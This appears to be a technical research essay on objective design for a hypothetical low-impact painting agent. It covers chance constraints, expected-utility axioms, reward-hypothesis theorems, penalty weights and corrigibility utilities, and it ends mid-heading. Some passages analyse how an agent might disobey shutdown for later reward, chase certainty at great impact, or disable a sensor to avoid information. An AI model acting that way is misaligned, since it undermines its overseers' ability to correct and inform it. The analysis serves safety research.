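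The capped lexicographic goal satisfies the first two axioms. The bare chance-constrained goal may not be complete, since it rules out both A and doing nothing without comparing them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't express goals with incomparable options. A designer can easily make the goal complete by treating all failing policies as tied, or by ranking them by P as V does, but the other two axioms still fail.

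For independence, let X and Z both be plan B, let Y be plan A, and let α = 3/8. The agent prefers B to A, so by independence it should prefer B (which is the same as B mixed with itself) to a mixture that gives A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise. But it prefers the mixture of A and B, because that mixture reaches 0.95 with an impact of 7 instead of 10.

To test continuity, call this mixture M. The agent prefers M to B and B to A, so continuity requires some blend of M and A to be exactly as good as B, but no blend is. Even if the agent follows M with probability 0.999 and A with probability 0.001, its success probability falls to 0.94995, which misses the threshold. The agent then ranks the blend below B, and even below C. It would accept an impact of 105 instead of about 7 for one extra success in 20,000 attempts. It prefers the blend to B only at α = 1, when it never follows A.

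The independence failure rules out every utility on outcomes. Under any such utility, M's expected utility is 3/8 of A's plus 5/8 of B's. If B's is higher than A's, then M's is lower than B's, but the agent ranks M above B. The same conflict arises in any menu where one plan misses the threshold and another exceeds it with more impact, because some mixture of the two meets the threshold exactly and has less impact than the plan that exceeds it.

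Operations researchers disagreed about a similar question in the 1980s. In 1985, R. Jagannathan introduced a utility function into chance-constrained problems and found that the value of information behaved normally, unlike in an earlier counterexample by R. A. Blau. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objects that Jagannathan's utility maximization isn't equivalent to the original problem, so the counterexample stands.

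### Capping outcomes or capping probability

A designer can cap the utility of outcomes so that a second pink car is worth nothing once there is a first. This respects independence, but the agent still values every gain in probability, as independence requires. Suppose the agent prefers a painted car with an impact of 10 to an unpainted car with the same impact. One policy paints the car with probability 0.98 and a second does so with probability 0.999, and both always have an impact of 10. The two policies have the same outcome across 98.1% of the probability, and in the remaining 1.9% only the second paints the car. By independence, the agent must prefer the second policy.

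Alternatively, the designer can cap P itself at 0.95. The agent is then indifferent between these two policies and has no reason to look for extra certainty. But any agent that prefers success to failure violates the independence axiom if it is indifferent to extra success probability above some level.

An agent that values every gain in probability doesn't have to go to extremes, however. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* argues that agents can maximize a utility function without taking over the world. It disputes the common argument that an agent with even a small goal, such as protecting one particular house, will always seek more power to make success more likely. The four plans support this, since an agent with λ = 101 chooses B over C. But it rejects C because the added certainty comes with too much impact, and it would go further if it could gain certainty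 with less. If a new plan succeeded with probability 0.999 and had an impact of 11, this agent would choose it over B, while the capped agent would keep B. That preference is of little concern when the impact measure is accurate. If the measure misses some kind of damage, the λ agent has a reason, which the capped agent lacks, to look for plans that exploit the error to gain certainty.

Giving up continuity but keeping independence doesn't reproduce the constrained goal's ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, a list of utilities can represent them, with the agent comparing expected values lexicographically. An uncapped lexicographic goal that puts success first and low impact second is of this type, and it leads the agent to C. The paper's own theorem concerns an outcome so bad that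 the agent would give up anything to make it slightly less likely. Treating an unpainted car as such an outcome also leads the agent to C. Since the constrained goal violates independence, no list of utilities of any length can represent it in this way.

| Goal | Independence | Continuity | Ordinal representation when the agent can mix plans freely | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize λP − I, with λ = 101 | yes | yes | yes | B |
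| Lexicographic, no cap | yes | no | no | C |
| Capped lexicographic | no | no | no | M |
| Chance-constrained, with failing policies ranked by P | no | no | yes | M |

An agent with the uncapped lexicographic goal satisfies independence even though no single utility ranks its policies. In the last row, by contrast, a single function ranks all policies, but the ranking violates independence.

The constrained agent's violation of independence also explains why it needs to randomize. An agent that satisfies the axiom never strictly prefers a mixture to every plan in it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that, under a condition on discounting, agents with lexicographic rewards always have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, just as in an ordinary MDP. The paper says constrained MDPs behave differently because they violate both independence and continuity, and concludes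 that the basic properties of optimal policies in MDPs don't depend on continuity.

### What the theorems about rewards rule out

In reinforcement learning, the *reward hypothesis* is Richard Sutton's proposal that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. If this were true of every goal, some reward would express the constrained goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a goal fits the hypothesis. The paper describes a goal as a preference order over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions, and adds a fifth axiom to the four above. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on the added step. For example, if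 γ is always 1 and the agent faces two histories with equal probability, it doesn't care which of them gets the extra step.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward on single steps, together with the discount factor γ, represents them. A revised version of their paper links to a formalization of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

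The fifth axiom matters only if the reward isn't allowed to depend on earlier steps. The first four guarantee a reward that can depend on the entire history, because the designer can define each step's reward as the change in utility when that step is added. The constrained goal violates two of those four, so even a reward that depends on the entire history couldn't express it, however good the agent's memory.

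Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained MDPs with an example in which an agent chooses left or right twice. The agent maximizes the expected value of a main reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at or above 0.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

An even chance of "right, left" and "right, right" gives an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the constraint, and the agent prefers it to "left, left", which doesn't. Mixing each of these two options evenly with "right, right" gives two new options that both meet the constraint. The first has an expected main reward of 1/4 and the second has 1/2, so the preference reverses.

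Their matching example for continuity wrongly treats "right, right" as breaking the constraint, although its second reward is 1, and the revised version repeats the error. The example works with "left, right" in its place. The agent prefers an even chance of "right, left" and "right, right" to an even chance of "left, right" and "right, right", because both meet the constraint and the first has a higher main reward. It ranks "left, right" last because that breaks the constraint. Blending any amount of "left, right" into the best option pushes the expected second reward below 0, so no blend is as good as the middle option.

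Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion more directly. Their ConSat goal ranks policies by one reward until it reaches a threshold and by a second reward after that. If the first reward measures success and the second measures low impact, this is the order that V represents. They prove that if any reward on states and actions reproduces a ranking of policies based on several objectives, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces ConSat's ranking except in trivial cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold or none does.

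The failure of λP − I left open the possibility that a cleverer reward would work, perhaps one that isn't built from success and impact at all. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules this out, because if any such reward worked, some weighted sum of success and impact would work too.

Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of several people. If every member of a group maximizes expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. In the painting task, the group would be one person who cares only about the car and another who cares only about side effects. The constrained goal isn't a weighted sum of their utilities because this group doesn't maximize expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem allows all lotteries over a finite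 set of outcomes, whereas Skalse and Abate had to prove their version for only the lotteries that policies in a given environment can produce.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. They argue that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies they do find. A designer who cares only about the final choice could accept a reward that only makes the right policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It gives the agent 1 point whenever it takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. With this reward, an agent would use plan B. But the designer would first have to solve the constrained problem to learn that B was best, and solve it again whenever the available plans changed,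 just as with λ. This method also can't make the agent strictly prefer M, since no reward makes a randomized policy the only optimal one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add three successively stronger axioms to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- If the past doesn't affect how the agent compares futures, each step has a reward and a factor that multiplies all later rewards.
- If the agent can also evaluate separate parts of a history independently, the factors disappear and utility is an ordinary sum of rewards.
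- If only the starting and final states matter, utility is the difference between a number for the final state and a number for the starting state.

The constrained goal falls outside all three cases regardless of these conditions, because each case also assumes independence and continuity. The third condition would also be strange for a low-impact agent, since damage that the agent causes and then repairs would not count.

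The theorems allow a different kind of reformulation. McMahan's approximation algorithm, for example, makes the allowance for expected failure part of the agent's state, and the agent then minimizes a total. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who require the states and actions to stay the same. The threshold now limits which actions the agent may take, but it still isn't part of the utility.

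### Does a rational agent have to satisfy independence?

The constrained agent is irrational if the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms define rational choice, as many people think they do. Others reject the independence axiom for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a parent with one treat and two children may well prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant defends a weaker standard of rationality that drops the independence axiom. Agents that meet this standard sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, as the constrained agent prefers M to both A and B. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop the axiom without being irrational or exploitable, and that several established alternatives to expected utility exist because they relax it.

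The usual reply, as Gustafsson describes it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, is that anyone who violates independence would in some series of choices have to act against their own preferences. The painting agent can run into this problem as soon as it tosses its coin. Suppose the agent may change its mind after the toss, but switching from A to B at that point adds one unit of impact. The agent prefers M to B, so it tosses. With probability 3/8 the coin selects A, which now succeeds only 90% of the time, so the agent switches to B and causes an impact of 11. Its success probability is 0.98 either way, and its average impact is

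5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 11 = 10.375.

If it had chosen B at the start, it would have had the same success probability with an impact of 10, which is 0.375 units lower.

The agent can avoid this loss in two ways. If it has foresight, it predicts that it will switch, sees that tossing the coin would lead to an expected impact of 10.375, and chooses B immediately. It then gives up the advantage of M. If it is *resolute*, it keeps to its original plan even when the coin selects A, so its expected impact is 7.

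| Agent | Success probability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses, then reconsiders | 0.98 | 10.375 |
| Foresees that it would reconsider | 0.98 | 10 |
| Tosses and keeps to the result | 0.95 | 7 |

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility. It lists both responses, foresight and resoluteness, among the common objections and has a chapter arguing against resolute choice. *Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a pump that exploits agents with cyclical preferences even when they have foresight, but questions whether being exploitable always shows that an agent is irrational.

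Some money-pump arguments also assume that an agent expects to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, avoid this assumption. They target agents whose choices depend on whether they know the odds, so their result doesn't apply directly to an agent that knows P for every plan. But their result does make it harder to dismiss money pumps in general by rejecting that assumption.

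The disagreement is about whether an agent can have a good reason to carry out a plan that it would no longer choose. This is a hard philosophical question for a person, but a designer can partly avoid it by building an agent that doesn't reconsider after a coin toss. *On The Independence Axiom* connects this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. According to the post, the agents least inclined to change how they decide may be ones that violate independence. A resolute painting agent avoids the loss in this example, but its owner may still end up with plan A.

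Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. A designer who had to give up an axiom would therefore rather give up continuity, which leads to the uncapped agent that chooses C. To stop the agent from pursuing ever more certainty, the designer has to give up independence, which has the stronger defense.

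## Is strict lexicographic priority the limit of vanishing secondary weights?

A common way to prioritize one goal over another is to maximize their sum, with a very small weight on the less important one. The painting agent would then maximize P − εI for some small positive ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, impact counts for less, so it seems that in the limit impact should only break ties, as it does in a lexicographic order.

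For a fixed, finite list of plans, strict lexicographic priority is the limit of vanishing secondary weights. But the limit depends on whether the designer caps the success probability before adding the secondary term. Without the cap, the agent ends up with plan C. With the cap, it ends up with the same policy as the chance-constrained agent, and does so while ε is still well above zero. How small ε must be depends on the list of plans, and no single value works for every list.

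### The two limits

Dividing P − εI by ε gives the score λP − I with λ = 1/ε, so shrinking ε is the same as increasing the weight on success. The agent switches to C once 1/ε exceeds 5,000 and never switches again, because no plan is more likely to succeed than C. Turner showed that a scaled penalty leads to plain maximization in this limit.

The capped sum is min(P, p) − εI. The table compares the two sums when the agent may mix the four plans. The mixture M uses A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8.

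| Weight ε | Best policy for P − εI | Best policy for min(P, 0.95) − εI |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.45 | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.01 to 0.45 | A | A |
| 0.0002 to 0.01 | B | M |
| below 0.0002 | C | M |

At ε = 0.005, for example, M has a capped score of 0.95 − 0.035 = 0.915, ahead of B at 0.90, A at 0.89 and C at 0.425. Reducing ε further doesn't change the choice.

### Why the weight doesn't have to vanish

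Let s be a policy's shortfall, the amount by which its success probability misses p, or zero if it doesn't. Then min(P, p) = p − s, and maximizing the capped sum is the same as minimizing

I + s/ε.

Under the capped sum, each unit of shortfall counts as much as 1/ε units of impact, and a surplus earns nothing. The Lagrangian also rewards a surplus, which is why A, B and M tied at λ = 100. With the capped sum, moving from M toward B only adds impact, and moving toward A makes the total worse whenever 1/ε is above 100, so M is the unique optimum for all such values.

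The argument works for any menu with no duality gap. Let I* be the lowest impact that reaches p. Since the dual problem has the value I*, every policy satisfies I(π) − λ*(P(π) − p) ≥ I*. A policy with a shortfall s > 0 therefore has an impact of at least I* − λ*s, and with the penalty added its total is at least

I* + (1/ε − λ*)s,

which is more than I* if ε is below 1/λ*. A policy that reaches the threshold pays no penalty, so its total is just its impact, which is at least I*. So for any ε below 1/λ*, the capped sum has exactly the same best policies as the chance-constrained goal.

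Optimization researchers call this an *exact penalty*, because it produces the constrained solution at a finite penalty weight. A penalty on the square of the shortfall s is not exact. Suppose the agent minimizes I + s²/ε. Between M and A the impact is 7 − 100s, so for small ε the best shortfall is 50ε. At ε = 0.0001 the agent succeeds with probability 0.945, and it reaches 0.95 only in the limit as ε goes to 0. The squared penalty's slope shrinks to zero near the threshold, whereas the capped sum penalizes shortfall at the same rate all the way there.

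If the agent must commit to one plan, there is a duality gap and the multiplier λ must be larger. B beats A when 0.95 − 10ε > 0.90 − 2ε, which requires ε < 0.00625, or a multiplier above 160 instead of 100. The capped sum can also select plans that no λ selects. Plan D, with success probability 0.96 and impact 9, always scores above B under the capped sum, and it scores above A once ε is below about 0.0071.

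Like the ordinal scores V and W, the capped sum isn't an expected utility, but it has no jumps, so it is easier to work with. A planner can add s to the linear program as a variable, require s ≥ p − P and s ≥ 0, and minimize I + s/ε. This program also has a solution when no policy reaches p. If A and doing nothing were the only plans, the agent would choose A at any ε below 0.45, as the capped lexicographic goal requires, while the chance-constrained problem would have no solution.

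### A finite menu always has a small enough weight

For a finite list of deterministic policies, a small enough ε gets the whole ranking right as well as the best choice. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between two capped success probabilities on the list, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest impacts. Then any ε below δ/R works:

- If π has a higher capped success probability than π′, it gains at least δ on the first term and loses at most εR on the second. Since εR < δ, π scores higher.
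- If the two policies have equal capped success probabilities, only the second term differs, so the one with less impact scores higher.

For the four plans, δ = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and R = 105, so any ε below about 0.00048 is enough. This bound is much smaller than the bound of 0.00625 for choosing B, because the full ranking must also put C above A. The same proof without the cap shows that P − εI gives the uncapped order for small enough ε. In that case δ is 0.019, the difference in P between C and B, so the bound is about 0.00018.

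A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the proof covers it. But with 10³⁰ policies, two success probabilities may differ by a tiny amount, which makes the bound on ε just as tiny.

If the agent can mix plans, differences in success probability can be arbitrarily small, so δ/R is zero and no ε ranks all the mixtures correctly. This also follows from Debreu's theorem. The agent can still choose the right mixture, because that choice depends only on λ*, which is finite when the menu's lower edge consists of finitely many straight pieces.

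With a curved edge, the agent's choice can match the lexicographic one only in the limit as ε goes to zero. Suppose the agent can choose any success probability P from 0.70 to 0.95, with an impact of 10 − 20√(0.95 − P). Impact rises more and more steeply as P approaches 0.95, where the slope is infinite. For small ε, the best shortfall is 100ε², so the agent misses the threshold slightly at every positive ε.

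### No weight works for every menu

Without B, λ* is about 1,040, so ε has to be below about 0.00096. An agent with ε = 0.005, which chose M while B was available, now chooses A, because the lowest-impact mixture of A and C that reaches 0.95 has an impact of about 54 and scores 0.68, while A scores 0.89.

A designer can't avoid this by starting with a smaller ε. Whatever value they choose, the menu could contain only two options, doing nothing and a plan that succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an impact above 0.95/ε. At ε = 0.001, an impact of 951 is enough. The agent then does nothing, although the constrained goal requires it to carry out the plan. Each finite menu has a weight that works, but the designer has to know the menu before choosing it, because no single weight works for all finite menus.

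Errors in ε are less dangerous here than errors in λ were, because under the capped sum the agent never prefers C to B, however small ε is. A designer can therefore choose a very small ε without making the agent pursue certainty. The remaining danger is that an agent with a small ε will accept a great deal of impact to reach the threshold, as an agent with the constrained goal would.

### A guarantee for every problem

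The same difficulty arises in planning for agents that may never reach their goal. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) examines the usual lexicographic criterion, which maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and then minimizes the expected cost of the runs that reach it. This is the uncapped order that ranks C first. Theorem 1 of the paper states that this criterion can make an agent accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

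They then consider an agent that may give up at any time and incur a penalty D. By Theorem 2, for any two policies with different success probabilities, the agent prefers the more reliable one if D is large enough. The proof uses a penalty above the more reliable policy's cost divided by the difference in success probability. For C against B, this gives 105/0.019 ≈ 5,526, slightly more than the 5,000 needed. But by Theorem 3, for every fixed D there is some problem in which the agent prefers a less reliable policy. For example, if the only sure route to the goal costs more than D, the agent may prefer a low-cost policy that might not reach the goal. Freire and Delgado prove similar results for agents that discount later costs.

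Their remedy is to bound the utility of cost. In their model, whose name stands for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, a run with total cost C has the utility

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

The function u decreases with cost but always stays between U_min and U_max. By Theorem 6, if K is greater than U_max − U_min, the agent prefers any run that reaches the goal to any run that doesn't, regardless of cost. This condition doesn't depend on the particular problem, so the designer can set K once.

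This is a priority among outcomes, and it doesn't carry over fully to probabilities. If π is more likely to succeed than π′, Theorem 7 says that the agent can prefer π′ only if

P(π′)/P(π) > K/(U_max − U_min + K).

Suppose π succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and π′ succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If u has a range of 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the agent chooses π, and would still do so if π's cost were a million. But a small enough difference in probability can still lead the agent to choose π′, so no finite K gives success strict priority in every problem.

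The proof of Theorem 7 assumes that failed runs have infinite cost, as when an agent gets stuck and accumulates cost forever, but a painting agent can fail with hardly any impact. Without the assumption, the guarantee bounds the difference in success probability instead of the ratio. The agent gives up at most (U_max − U_min)/K in success probability. In the example, K would have to be at least 100.

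Freire and Delgado tested the model on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts on one bank, near a waterfall, and has to reach the opposite bank. Each step carries a penalty of 1. Walking to a bridge at the far end and back carries a total penalty of 201 and never fails. Swimming is shorter, but at each move in the water the current carries the agent toward the waterfall with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version.

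The lexicographic criterion always chooses the bridge, however gentle the current. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 1, the new model reached the goal with probability above 0.96 in all three versions, although the theory guaranteed only 0.5. With the strongest current, it achieved a lower success probability than penalties and discounting did for the same expected cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion. But e^(−0.1C) flattens as costs rise, which makes the agent more willing to take risks on cost, and *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) describes the same kind of utility as risk-prone. The trade-off improved when Freire and Delgado replaced 0.1 with smaller values.

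### How strong is the priority?

*Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (Crispino, 2023) defines a general version of this kind of guarantee, called *α-strong* priority. A criterion has it if, in every problem, it ranks π at least as high as π′ only when P(π) is at least α times P(π′). Lexicographic criteria that put success first are 1-strong. Crispino proves that no fixed penalty or discount factor guarantees any α above zero. For example, an agent with penalty D may be indifferent between giving up immediately and taking a route that costs more than D.

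With a bounded cost utility, the designer can choose any α below 1. If u has a range of 1, Theorem 7 requires K to be at least α/(1 − α), which is 19 for α = 0.95 and 999 for α = 0.999.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* illustrates the property with a traveler who is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of arriving on time is 0.999 if the traveler leaves now, 0.998 if they leave in two hours, and 0 if they stay home. Lexicographic priority requires leaving now, while 0.998-strong priority allows either departure time but rules out staying home.

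According to Crispino and colleagues, the only other known criterion that offers a guarantee for every α is α-MCMP, which minimizes expected cost among policies that achieve a fraction α of the highest attainable success probability. This is the chance-constrained goal with a relative threshold. A constraint and a bounded utility can therefore give the same guarantee, but the constrained agent lowers its success probability as far as the constraint allows if that reduces expected cost at all, while the agent with the bounded utility gives up success only when the saving in cost is worth it.

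### What bounding does to impact

A designer can combine the bound with the cap and have the agent maximize

K × min(P, 0.95) − I/(1 + I).

The second term is always between 0 and 1, so if some plan in the menu reaches 0.95, the agent's choice must succeed with probability at least 0.95 − 1/K. With K = 1,000, this is 0.949 for every such menu. Raising the cap to 0.951 guarantees 0.95 whenever some plan reaches 0.951. Bounding the impact term therefore lets the designer set the weight in advance, with a small error whose size the designer can choose.

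Bounding the impact score is a problem for a low-impact agent because it makes large impacts score almost the same. An impact of 10 counts as 0.909, an impact of 105 as 0.991 and an impact of a million as 0.999999. With K = 1,000, an agent still below the threshold would increase its impact from 105 to a million for about one extra success in 100,000 attempts. Any bounded score for an unlimited quantity has to flatten somewhere, so another formula would only change where the problem occurs.

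The effect can even appear during a single task. Freire and colleagues prove that with an exponential cost utility, there is a total cost beyond which the best policy is lexicographic, meaning that the agent maximizes its success probability and uses cost only to break ties. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), an agent that has already accumulated a cost of 100 can lose only e^(−10), or about 0.000045, of further utility, while success is still worth K. If cost is impact and K = 1, the agent would then accept unlimited further damage for an increase of 0.005 percentage points in its chance of success. An agent that spills paint over half the street early on would have almost no reason to be careful afterward.

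Here the secondary weight literally vanishes, though the designer did not choose this. A linear impact term penalizes each further unit of damage equally, but then no fixed weight guarantees that the threshold is met.

### Weight gaps between safety goals

Some alignment researchers also use weighted sums to enforce priorities. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an assistant that humans can correct and shut down. In the simplest version, the assistant can act on its own, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the five utilities measure, in order of priority,

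1. deference to the human,
2. keeping the off switch usable,
3. truthfulness,
4. low impact, and
5. success at the task.

Deference and truthfulness are each worth 1 or −1. The switch and impact terms lie between −1 and 0, and the task is worth between −B and B. Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant respects the order exactly if the weights decrease down the list and satisfy three conditions:

- W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
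- W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅, where c_min is the impact term's smallest nonzero violation.

Each condition compares the agent's loss from a violation with the most it could gain from it. Acting without approval loses the agent 2α₁, because U₁ drops from 1 to −1, and gains it at most 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from impact and 2Bα₅ from the task. Dividing this comparison by two gives W1. The same steps for a lie give W2. Any nonzero impact loses at least |c_min|α₄ and gains at most 2Bα₅, which gives W3. None of the conditions includes α₂, because an assistant that always waits never disables the switch.

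If B = 1, these are some of the smallest whole-number weights that work:

| Smallest impact violation | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ | α₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 3,004 | 2,003 | 2,002 | 2,001 | 1 |

W3 has the same form as the bound for finite menus, which required the weight on success relative to impact to exceed R/δ, the largest possible gain on the lower goal divided by the smallest possible loss on the higher one. If violations could be arbitrarily small, the required weights would have no upper limit. Nayebi argues that the impact term takes finitely many values, so a smallest violation exists. But the smallest violation may be tiny, because the impact term compares averages over the assistant's beliefs, and a single observation may shift those beliefs only slightly.

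The method suits deference and truthfulness better than it suits success probability. An assistant decides whether to wait or to lie, so each violation has a fixed size. If it lies in one case in a million, the loss and the possible gain shrink by the same factor, so lying is still a mistake. The painting agent can only choose among plans with different chances of success. It can pick one that is slightly less likely to work, and the difference may be far smaller than any δ the designer had in mind.

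Nayebi also ranks low impact above the task, the reverse of the goal studied here. An agent that ranked the four plans this way would do nothing, since doing nothing has no impact. Nayebi's assistant always asks for approval, and a human then decides whether the task goes ahead.

Meeting the three conditions narrowly leaves little room for error. Nayebi's upper bound on the probability of a violation is the total error times the sum of 1/Δ over three safety margins Δ. The total error is the utility lost through imperfect planning plus four times the largest error in the learned weighted sum. In the first row of the table, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the sum of 1/Δ is about 11. Even with perfect planning, an error of 0.01 in the learned weighted sum could lead to violations up to 44% of the time. Larger margins reduce this figure, but larger weights magnify errors in the utilities they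 multiply.

Over many steps, disobeying now may bring the agent more reward later. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the later gain could be up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward for a single step. Raising α₁ by 1 adds 2 to the agent's immediate loss from disobeying, but it also adds 2γ/(1 − γ) to the possible later gain, because later deference earns α₁ too. A larger α₁ therefore can't secure the guarantee by itself when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.9, the possible gain grows nine times as fast as the loss. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards in such cases. Strict lexicographic priority wouldn't remove the difficulty, because an agent that puts total deference first would also disobey once if this let it defer more often later.

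### Does safety need infinite weights?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that finite weights aren't enough. Its example is an agent that should help with tasks but always comply with an instruction to shut down. The agent's utility is the value of its tasks plus a bonus γ for complying, where γ is an amount of utility and not a discount factor. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 1, a bonus of 10 is enough for nine tasks but not for eleven. Since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough.

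An infinite bonus fails in a different way, because every act that complies would have infinite value and the agent couldn't tell a useful one from a useless one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep the two quantities separate and compare them lexicographically, with compliance first. Such a utility is *non-Archimedean*, which here means that no number of completed tasks outweighs one refusal to shut down. Ordinary numbers are Archimedean, since enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any given larger amount.

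The argument depends on task values adding up without limit. If the designer bounds the total value of all tasks, as Freire and Delgado bound the utility of cost, a finite bonus above that bound works for any number of tasks. The agent then has little reason to do the thousandth task well, but it still complies. A finite bonus can't provide strict priority when the agent is unsure whether an act will count as compliance, because a small enough risk of disobeying may be worth taking for a task.

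Strict priority also handles small risks badly, as Benavoli and colleagues recognize. If "do not kill" comes before everything else, the agent can't drive to fetch a coffee, since every drive carries some chance of killing someone. They consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. It also helps that an agent can usually comply with certainty, so many acts tie on compliance and the agent can choose among them by how well they serve its tasks. Driving routes rarely tie on the risk of death, and plans rarely tie on the probability of painting a car.

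A threshold creates the missing ties. A designer could treat all drives with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a death as equally safe, and let the agent choose the quickest. This is again a chance constraint, and its effect doesn't depend on infinite weights. If ε were an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number, P − εI would match the uncapped lexicographic order on every menu, and the agent would still choose C. The agent would choose M only under the capped sum, because the cap determines which differences in P take priority over impact.

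Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement lexicographic utilities in a real system. If the problem is small enough to write as a linear program, the painting agent can first compute the highest attainable value of min(P, 0.95), and then minimize impact among the policies that attain it. This requires neither a tiny weight nor an infinitesimal one.

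## What happens when the agent learns something and plans again?

Whether a plan reaches the threshold depends on what the agent knows. A plan that works in 95 cases out of 100 meets a threshold of p = 0.95, but once the agent learns which case it is in, the same plan is either certain to work or certain to fail. The designer has to decide whether the agent should then apply the threshold again or keep to a policy that met it beforehand.

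### Rust under the paint

Suppose the old paint on a car is sound with probability 0.95, and otherwise there is rust under it. Apart from doing nothing, the agent has two plans:

- The *cheap plan* is to paint over the old coat. It has an impact of 1 and succeeds only if the old paint is sound.
- The *costly plan* is to strip the car to the metal and repaint it. It has an impact of 10 and always succeeds.

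Without further information, the cheap plan succeeds with probability exactly 0.95, so the agent uses it and the expected impact is 1.

Now suppose that a free inspection shows the agent whether there is rust before it starts. If it applies the threshold again after the inspection, it uses the cheap plan on sound paint and the costly plan on rust. Its expected impact is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45.

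The free inspection has added 0.45 units of impact. An agent that foresees this would accept up to 0.45 units of other impact to avoid learning the result, for instance by disabling the sensor.

The designer can instead apply the threshold once, to the whole policy, before the inspection. The agent may then paint over sound paint and do nothing about rust, because this policy succeeds with probability 0.95. Its expected impact is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The inspection reduces expected impact by 0.05 units because the agent no longer paints cars on which the paint won't hold.

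| Inspection and threshold | On sound paint | On rust | Success probability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | cheap plan | cheap plan | 0.95 | 1 |
| Inspection, threshold applied again afterward | cheap plan | costly plan | 1 | 1.45 |
| Inspection, threshold applied only in advance | cheap plan | nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agent that applies the threshold again has more impact, but it also succeeds every time. A success probability above 0.95 doesn't count toward its goal, though, so if the agent can randomize, it carries out the chosen plan only 95% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Its expected impact is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 9.5 ≈ 1.38. It succeeds exactly as often as the agent that applied the threshold in advance, with about 45% more impact.

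### Why free information shouldn't hurt

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) restates the classical argument that an agent that can ignore what it learns is never worse off for learning it. The agent can still follow any policy that makes the same choice whatever it learns, and adding options can't raise the lowest impact available. The argument covers the agent that applies its threshold in advance.

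The paper studies agents that know only a range of possible probabilities. It proves that free information can harm such an agent if the agent has to act on what it learns. Applying the threshold again puts the painting agent in a similar position. "Paint over the old coat whatever the inspection shows" was an acceptable policy before the inspection, but it no longer meets the threshold once the agent has found rust. Sulganik and Zilcha's *The Value of Information* treats the general case, where the available options depend on the signal. The paper on imprecise probabilities also credits Wakker with showing that violations of the independence axiom can make an agent avoid information.

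### Blau's dilemma

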